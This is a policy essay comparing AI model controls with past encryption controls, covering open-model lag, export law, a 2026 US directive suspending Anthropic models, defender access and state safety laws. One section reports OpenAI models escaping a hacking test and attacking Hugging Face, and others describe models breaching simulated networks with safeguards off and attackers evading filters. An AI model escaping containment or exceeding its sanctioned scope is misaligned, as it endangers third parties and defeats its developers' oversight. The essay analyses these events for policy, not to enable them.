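A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, the best open model succeeds half the time on tasks of about seven hours.

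The lag also varies by ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when Moonshot published its weights. But it scored 32 percent in a joint British and American test of how well models exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, according to CAISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Anyone deciding whether a release is dangerous should look at the lag in the dangerous ability, which may be much longer than the general lag.

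It is less certain whether open models are catching up. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months, and if both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That extrapolation is shaky, particularly if open developers depend on copying closed models. Raschka's lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, so they did not decline steadily. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark is designed around the models of its time.

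All these comparisons cover models the public can use. If a closed developer has a stronger unreleased model, open models are further behind than the figures indicate.

### What a few months can buy

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the clearest test of this argument so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, an open model, had strong abilities of the same kind. The company has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked, but finding thousands of flaws would be a substantial benefit from a short delay.

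A discovered software flaw remains dangerous until the developer fixes it and users install the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its open code before users receive them. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Defenders who use a head start to find flaws can therefore lose much of the benefit if updates ship slowly.

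A delay is useful if it gives defenders enough time to put a defense in place. A few months may be enough to repair a browser that updates itself, but perhaps not a hospital's old equipment. The present lag would help very little against a new virus, for which a vaccine could take years. The case for delay is therefore stronger in cybersecurity, where open models are already quite capable, than in biology, where a restriction would have to last longer to be of any use.

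A short delay can also impose little burden. Z.ai's safety evaluation of GLM-5.3 delayed the release of the weights by only two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That left little time for repairs, but outsiders could examine the model while the company could still change its mind.

The public gained less from delaying the spread of encryption. While the controls lasted, police and intelligence agencies could read more messages, but ordinary people went without protection, and nobody was using the time to build a defense against encryption.

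### Protection, attack and back doors

Strong encryption mostly protects its user. Criminals can use it to hide their activity, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but they can't use it to find a way into a network. A frontier model can help people find security flaws, whether to repair or attack them, so the success of unrestricted encryption is weak evidence that unrestricted access to such a model would turn out well.

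Safeguards on hosted models also differ from Clipper's back door in what a failure exposes. Anyone who stole the escrowed keys could have listened to law-abiding users. If a filter on a hosted model fails, someone gets an answer the developer meant to withhold, but the failure doesn't expose other customers' secrets. Monitoring is a closer parallel to Clipper, because a developer that stores conversations to detect misuse creates a collection worth stealing, much like the wiretap systems that Salt Typhoon reportedly reached.

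### Whether weights are speech

A US law against publishing model weights would be harder to defend in court if the First Amendment protects weights the way the *Junger* court said it protects source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar distinction, predicting that courts will protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

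An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models consist of modeled expression and have a clear claim to be pure speech. A law restricting them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn. The essay adds that AI systems could still be regulated. Dean Ball, who wants courts to protect frontier AI as expression, has dismissed reliance on the slogan "code is speech" as "copium," according to *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

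Rozenshtein is more persuasive on the comparison with *Bernstein*, since hardly anyone can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code. But a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them is also sharing knowledge, and a court might find that hard to ignore. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. The panel in *Bernstein* objected to open-ended official discretion, so clear criteria, deadlines and prompt court review would address much of its concern.

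### What export controls can reach

Current US export law does little to restrict weights that are already public. Stout explains that putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its model. Freely published software generally falls outside the export regulations. The main emergency sanctions law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to survive in court more easily.

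The Biden administration accepted this limit in January 2025. Its export rule covered the weights of certain closed models and excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* (2025) argues that extending such controls to open models would force developers to check every user's identity. This would end open access, and thieves and intermediaries would still get around the checks. The article instead proposes assessing each model and giving only vetted researchers access to the most dangerous ones. That approach also addresses domestic misuse, which export controls do not cover.

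Governments can still act before a model is published, or regulate the companies that supply its developer or host it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints. They can limit a developer's supply of chips, and related rules can restrict the companies that host its model. These measures make a model harder to build or use at scale.

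### Which AI controls resemble those on encryption

Rules against downloading or keeping published weights resemble the encryption controls most closely. Copies cross borders as easily as PGP did, and enforcing the rules would require searching private computers. Requiring open models to carry a permanent monitor would repeat the Clipper chip's main problem, because users could remove the monitor or choose a foreign model without one.

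A ban on publication that covers only American developers is almost as weak at present. By Raschka's measure, anyone denied Amazon Ergo in December 2026 could have downloaded a stronger Chinese model. The ban might still matter if an American open model led in a particular dangerous ability, and it would be much stronger if China adopted a similar rule. Otherwise, as an August 2026 essay in Just Security argues, it would probably push the rest of the world toward Chinese models without slowing China down.

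Controls on closed services have no close counterpart in the encryption dispute. Customer checks, filters and account closures affect criminals as well as honest users. Attackers can use fraudulent accounts and tricks for getting past filters, but those who want the strongest model have to defeat the controls or wait. Limits on chips and very large training runs act on things that governments can find, although the 2007 export rule suggests that these limits will have less effect as substitutes improve.

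A required test before publication takes place while the developer can still withhold the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. Foreign developers could ignore an American test, and nothing forced Z.ai to spend two weeks on its own test. But the futility argument is weak against a measure this modest, since stopping or delaying even a few dangerous releases would justify a short delay for the rest.

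## The argument that defenders need the same models as attackers

The futility argument holds that controls on AI don't stop attackers. Many security professionals go further and argue that controls help attackers, because they take tools away from the people who protect networks. Their reasoning runs:

1. A model that can find a flaw in software for someone who wants to fix it can also find it for someone who wants to exploit it.
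2. Companies and public bodies obey restrictions on such a model.
3. Attackers ignore the restrictions or use another model that is nearly as good.
4. So a restriction disarms defenders first.

Step 1 is largely true of software. Whether step 3 is true depends on the model and can change within months. The argument also requires that defenders who have the model can act on what it finds.

### The June 2026 order

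In a May 2026 letter published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), members of Congress asked the national cyber director to expand trusted defenders' access to models that find software flaws. President Trump's executive order of June 2 partly met this request. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain that it provided for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and gave state and local authorities more access to defensive AI tools. It also directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing powerful new models, under which developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly specified 90 days, according to A&O Shearman. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order ruled out mandatory licensing.

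The same day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release of models as capable as Mythos Preview would need very robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. Within ten days the company released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted users, but has filters meant to block most hacking work. Anthropic said that government and private testers had attacked these filters for thousands of hours without finding a way around all of them.

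On June 12, the Commerce Department responded to a report of weak safeguards with an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including U.S. residents and Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given no specific details of their concern. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, had the ability in question. It also said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts."

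Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Dean Ball instead blamed the administration, which was willing to sell advanced chips to China but would not let Britons use these models.

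### The security professionals' letter

That weekend Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the directive. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening, including those of executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, and that GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do what had alarmed officials.

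If they were right about those other models, removing Fable did little to stop attackers, but it also did less harm to defenders, who could use the same substitutes. Fable's filters already kept it from doing much security work. Stamos himself said that nobody could give it the whole kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and ask it to find every security bug.

The signers had a stronger case about Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already vetted its users as defenders. Nationality was also a poor way to tell defenders from attackers. Anthropic's vetted program, Project Glasswing, was expanding to organizations in more than 15 countries, but the directive treated the security team at an overseas power company like a foreign spy agency.

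Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "we must assume" attackers already have frontier models or ones almost as powerful. This is a sensible assumption for a security team, which loses little by overestimating attackers, but it is a poor basis for policy because the value of a restriction depends on whether attackers actually have such models.

The government backed down in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On June 30 it lifted the controls altogether. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to do in return:

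- look for security risks and address them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Bove adds that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

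The controls lasted 18 days, which is too short to show whether they left networks less safe, but they gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the American directive and advertised that customers anywhere could run it. Z.ai must have built the model well before then, but the directive made its sales pitch much stronger.

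### Finding flaws and repairing them

Whether wide access favors defense depends partly on who finds a flaw first and how long the repair takes. Let D be the day defenders find a flaw, R the number of days they need to write a patch and get people to install it, and A the day an attacker can first exploit it. Users are then exposed for

E = D + R − A

days, or not at all if the result is zero or less.

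Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI a skilled spy agency would find a flaw on day 50, defenders on day 200 and a criminal gang on day 220. Anyone who gets a new model finds the flaw ten days later, and fixing it takes 60 days.

| Who has the model | Days exposed to the gang | Days exposed to the spy agency |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 210 |
| Attackers only, from day 0 | 250 | 250 |
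| Everyone, from day 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Defenders from day 0, attackers from day 90 | 0 | 20 |

The second row shows the case the letter's signers fear, which is by far the worst for users. If everyone gets the model at once, users are exposed for the whole 60-day repair time. That is much better for users facing the spy agency, which would otherwise have found the flaw long before the defenders did, but slightly worse for users facing the gang, which would have found it later. Wide access therefore helps most against skilled attackers, and it can hurt against those who would otherwise have been too slow.

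Stamos had skilled attackers in mind when he told Axios that the Chinese were stockpiling software flaws. But the table also shows that giving defenders a head start protects users better than simultaneous access does, and a head start requires withholding the model from others for a while.

The repair time, R, depends on who makes the repair. It is short for a browser that updates itself, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may take weeks to read many AI-generated reports. If nobody will ever repair a device, such as an old hospital scanner, finding more of its flaws mainly helps attackers, unless its owner can disconnect or replace it.

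AI can also shorten the time it takes to fix flaws. Many of the organizations using Mythos Preview had it write patches and check new software before release. Flaws caught before release never expose anyone, so wide access could favor defenders in the long run even if it favors attackers at first.

### Flaws found and attacks seen in 2026

Defenders at only about 50 organizations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in two months. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching such flaws.

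Patching has sped up as well. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October and large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. His figures cover the patches developers issued and don't show how many machines received them.

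When Horne spoke on November 3, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both could be true, since attackers may have used AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This supports step 3 of the argument, because attackers were getting capable models despite the restrictions on the best ones. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Many victims probably needed basic security work more than a frontier model.

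Defenders may also get less out of the same model. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the computer it is attacking, but a bank that lets an agent change its live systems could cut off its own customers, so it has to test each change first.

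### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI has also tracked how quickly the best closed models are improving at attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

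*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute on December 1, reported that both models had broken into this network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in June, never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

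AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack. Thesis9 adds that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the models found routes into a network whose design had already passed a security review. A company could use such a model to find similar routes into its own network before an attacker does. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by saying organizations must reassess their resilience now.

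This is good evidence that defenders can benefit from these models, but it doesn't show that they would benefit as much as attackers. To test that, the institute would need to have one copy of a model defend the network while another attacked it.

In the summer, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI warned, however, that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* calls the time available for repairs "the defenders' window." Until an open model catches up, attackers who want this level of ability have to get past a closed developer's safeguards or steal the model.

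### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to defend itself against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, that had escaped from a hacking test.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew who was responsible for the attack, which its own AI-assisted monitoring had detected. The commercial models it first tried for the investigation blocked its requests because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Running the model on their own machines also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

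Supporters of wide access quickly cited the incident. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), David Sacks says that American companies have no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, says open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission." In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. He adds that Fable 5 refused even to proofread his article.

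People worried about AI safety drew a different conclusion from the incident. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, told Kahn and Forlini (*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026) that such models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable." OpenAI (2026) concluded that it needed better containment and monitoring, and that security teams should apply for vetted access to its models. It admitted Hugging Face to its vetted access program after the attack.

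Hugging Face was more cautious than many of the people who cited it. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

The incident is strong evidence that filters can obstruct legitimate defense at a bad moment, but weaker evidence that defenders need the same models as attackers. Hugging Face could do its analysis with GLM-5.2, a model months behind the frontier at hacking, probably because reading an intruder's records is easier than breaking in. The attacking models were unrestricted because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test, and they were not available to criminals in that form.

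Hugging Face might have avoided the trouble with filters if it had joined a vetted access program earlier. Many companies, however, won't think to apply until someone attacks them. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, but in June it was expanding its own program to about 200 organizations. Unless vetting becomes much faster, most defenders will have to rely on filtered models or open ones.

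### Why biology is different

The case for giving defenders the same models as attackers depends on defenders being able to fix the vulnerabilities they find. Amodei argued in July that this could take years in biology.

The history of Covid-19 gives him some support. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Most of the time went into testing and production. A better model could shorten the design work, but that was already quick.

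One counterargument is that attackers are slow too. They have to grow and handle a virus in a laboratory, where the AI models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage. Some defenses also work before anyone knows which virus is coming. Governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders. Finally, scientists need capable models to develop vaccines and treatments, so broadly restricting those models could slow them down.

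These are good reasons to doubt that attackers must win in biology, but weaker reasons to give everyone the strongest biological models, because people who install ventilation or check DNA orders have little need for them. Vaccine developers do need good models, but they are few enough that AI developers or governments could vet most of them. Cybersecurity has far more defenders, because nearly every organization has computers to protect.

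Developers may also be able to separate helpful and dangerous abilities more easily in biology than in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, though further training might undo it.

### When the claim holds

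The claim that restrictions disarm defenders is strongest when attackers already have a comparable model and defenders can repair flaws quickly. It was largely right about the June order. If Anthropic and the letter's signers were correct about the substitutes, attackers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. The order also cut off vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5, though a narrower order could have let them keep their access. The same objection applies to filters that block someone investigating an attack in progress, but a developer can answer it by approving security teams in advance.

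The claim is much weaker against a staged release that gives defenders a model first. Such a release restricts access, but it lets defenders repair flaws before most attackers can find them. Opponents can fairly complain if the first group is too small or leaves out the people who write the patches, but they can then ask for a larger group without asking for a public release. The claim is weakest where defenders can't fix the problem in time, as with some old equipment or a new virus.

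A restriction justified at first can also become harmful. Once an open model can do the same things, attackers no longer need the closed one, and keeping the restriction mostly burdens defenders. Officials could plan for this by requiring a review of a restriction when tests show that an open model has caught up in the dangerous ability.

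## The argument that safety rules protect large firms and burden small ones

Opponents of safety rules often say that large AI companies want such rules because they keep smaller rivals out. This complaint combines two claims. The capture claim is that large laboratories seek rules in order to block competitors. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The burden claim is that the rules would crush small developers, whoever wrote them and for whatever reason.

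The claim that large firms seek safety rules to weaken their rivals and the claim that such rules burden small developers can each be true without the other. A rule can be impossible for volunteers to follow even if no company lobbied for it. A company can also support a law in the hope of weakening its rivals and end up the only one bound by it.

The claim that safety rules burden small firms more rests on the fact that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs every developer $3 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 10 percent of revenue for a start-up that earns $30 million, but 0.015 percent for a laboratory that earns $20 billion. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting smaller developers, so the burden depends largely on where a law sets its threshold and on what happens to small firms that rely on a developer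 above it.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, made the best-known version of the capture claim in a June 2023 essay. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. As Fortune (2023) explains, Prohibition appealed both to devout Baptists who believed that alcohol was ruining the country and to bootleggers who stood to get rich by selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and executives who would profit from less competition are the bootleggers. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his conclusion that the bootleggers usually win and get "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel."

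He had some reason for suspicion. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. But Altman also asked senators to spare small companies and open-source projects, and in 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous."

Andreessen's theory predicts who will gain from a rule, but it doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about the danger. The theory also applies to Andreessen himself, who invests in start-ups and profits when they have fewer rules to follow. Testing it requires looking at what particular companies asked for and who had to comply with particular laws.

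### Ball, Sacks and "AI communism"

The capture claim resurfaced in July 2026. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, published a long post about it on X. onusoz (2026) reposted Ball's full text with a sarcastic remark about "crony capitalist cartels."

Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist," meaning that they slow AI down. Spelled out, his argument runs roughly like this:

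1. Frontier models require enormous investment.
2. Free models that come close to the frontier make this investment less attractive.
3. If open models come to dominate, private companies will stop paying for the next advance.
4. The state will then have to provide AI as "digital public infrastructure."

He called this probable outcome "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape." As evidence, he recalled that while he worked in government, self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federally funded data center costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would have used it to train models at a subsidy and then given them away.

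Ball caused more trouble with another passage, in which he guessed that the Trump administration would realize that its "best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open models. It would not need a ban, because agencies could issue bulletins warning that the models might contain backdoors, and regulated businesses would stay away. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote. He added that officials should avoid frightening the large cloud companies into dropping the models, because start-ups would then turn to sketchier hosts.

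White House adviser David Sacks had already warned that day that America was "tying itself in knots" with data-center bans and proposals for federal approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Over the weekend he answered Ball, writing that the leading closed labs were already a duopoly in revenue and "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." He called using regulatory uncertainty as a weapon completely unacceptable.

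Ball replied that he had made a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supported open models until they became too dangerous, according to IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026). His original post partly supports this. In it, he wrote that he might accept open models as risky as K3, which he thought made the world only slightly more dangerous. But he also called the strategy the best one available and described a "happy middle ground" for carrying it out, so readers could reasonably have taken it as advice.

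The post is weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to eliminate open models. Ball was one employee, and the company signed the July letter against premature restrictions about a week later. The method he described would still be an effective form of regulatory capture, because a bank regulator can issue a vague warning with almost none of the court-reviewable reasons that a formal ban requires.

Sacks also had a financial interest in AI. In *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, Dellinger (2026) notes that Sacks reportedly holds nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI, and argues that Sacks cares less about open source than about stopping regulation in general.

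Stout disputes the economic argument by pointing out that privately supplied public goods are common, with open-source software as the standard example. Linux copied many functions of Windows without ending investment in computing, because companies found other things to sell. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers value frontier models, they will keep paying for them despite free substitutes, and if they switch, the models weren't worth their price.

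This second point overlooks how long a developer needs to recover its costs. Suppose that a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until a free open model matches it. The developer needs six months to recover its money. If the open model catches up after four, the developer is $1 billion short, even though customers gladly paid for the lead while it lasted. Ball's worry is therefore coherent, and how serious it is depends on how long the lead lasts and what customers will pay for it. The early signs did not support his worry. Late that July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that businesses were still paying Anthropic's premium prices and that the company was preparing to go public.

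Stout is more convincing about remedies. If Chinese labs sell below cost to ruin American ones, existing trade law treats that as dumping and requires evidence of underpricing and injury. He doubts that a case would succeed, because predatory pricing normally pays off only if the seller can raise prices later, which is hard to do with a model it has given away. Ball's scenario would protect American firms without anyone having to prove underpricing or injury.

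### What SB 1047 required

California's Senate Bill 1047 is a good test of the burden claim because opponents made specific predictions that anyone can check against its text. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024.

The bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as much computing, according to a June analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

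The developer of a covered model had to write a safety protocol before training and be able to shut the model down. It had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm," such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

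Opponents said this would drive away start-ups and end open releases. The California Chamber of Commerce made the most precise objections, and lawmakers acted on several. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of a later version of the bill, contains further changes.

| Objection or problem | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers had to vouch for a model before training it, when nobody could test it | A developer could claim an exemption by certifying in advance that its model would be safe | No exemption; every covered developer has the same duties |
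| Developers of open models would need a kill switch | A shutdown rule with exceptions that were hard to interpret | Developers must be able to shut down only copies they control |
| A firm that fine-tuned a model might become its legal developer | A computing threshold but no minimum cost | The firm must also spend more than $10 million on fine-tuning |
| Nobody can promise that a model is safe | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care," a familiar standard in common law |

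The committee's first change responded to the Chamber's complaint that developers could not use the exemption without training a model first. It removed the exemption, which probably disappointed the Chamber.

The committee also found a flaw that mattered for open models. Under the June text, a developer stayed responsible for altered versions of its model until someone else had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing in the original threshold. But fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with far less. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It compared these with the company's statement that behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the training data. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against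 up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations of outside training.

Later amendments reduced this problem, but developers still had to test for the risks of future modifications, including the removal of safeguards. This duty was most burdensome for publishers of open models.

The predictions were mostly wrong about start-ups themselves. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* stresses that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill did not apply to anyone below its spending thresholds, and that only another law could change this. Supporters of the bill wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties, which matches the bill's text.

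Start-ups that build on free models from large companies could still have suffered indirectly. Meta's largest model in 2024, Llama 3.1, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which put it below the threshold. If the bill had later led Meta to withhold a bigger model, those start-ups would have lost a supplier even if they had no obligations under the bill themselves. This version of the burden claim was sound but limited, because a developer could still publish a covered model after testing it and finding no unreasonable risk. Start-ups would mainly have lost models that failed testing or that a cautious company preferred not to test.

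### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but his main objection was almost the opposite of the start-ups' complaint. He thought a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

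A law that answered these objections could easily have applied to more small firms. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building a very powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers," Legal Dive reported.

### One start-up and one laboratory under four laws

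Three states have since passed narrower laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

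In a hypothetical comparison, a start-up earns $30 million a year and spends $2 million adapting a mid-sized open model for lawyers, while a laboratory earns $20 billion and spends $500 million training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Law | Who has the main duties | The start-up | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, or $10 million for large-scale fine-tuning | No developer duties | Safety protocol, tests, shutdown ability, audits, incident reports within 72 hours |
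| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | No frontier duties | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | No frontier duties | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No frontier duties | Duties similar to those above, plus yearly audits from 2028 |

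The claim that safety rules burden small firms is false for these two companies under every law. Only the laboratory pays for compliance, so the laws slightly favor the start-up, which is the smaller firm.

The result changes for a start-up with rich investors and few customers. If it spent $200 million to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047 would have given it the same duties as the laboratory. Under SB 53, it has to publish a report on the model, disclose serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't need the full safety framework. When someone modifies an existing model, SB 53 also counts the computing used to train the original, so a firm that fine-tunes a very large open model might fall into this lighter category too.

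Revenue thresholds protect challengers at some cost in safety, because a dangerous model is no safer when it comes from a company without customers.

### Europe's open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some developers from certain duties because their models are open, not because the developers are small. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model. Developers that publish the weights and release the model under a free and open-source license are exempt from these duties, but they must still respect copyright and summarize their training data.

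A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk," which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A restrictive license can also disqualify a model. Kimi K3's license probably would, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

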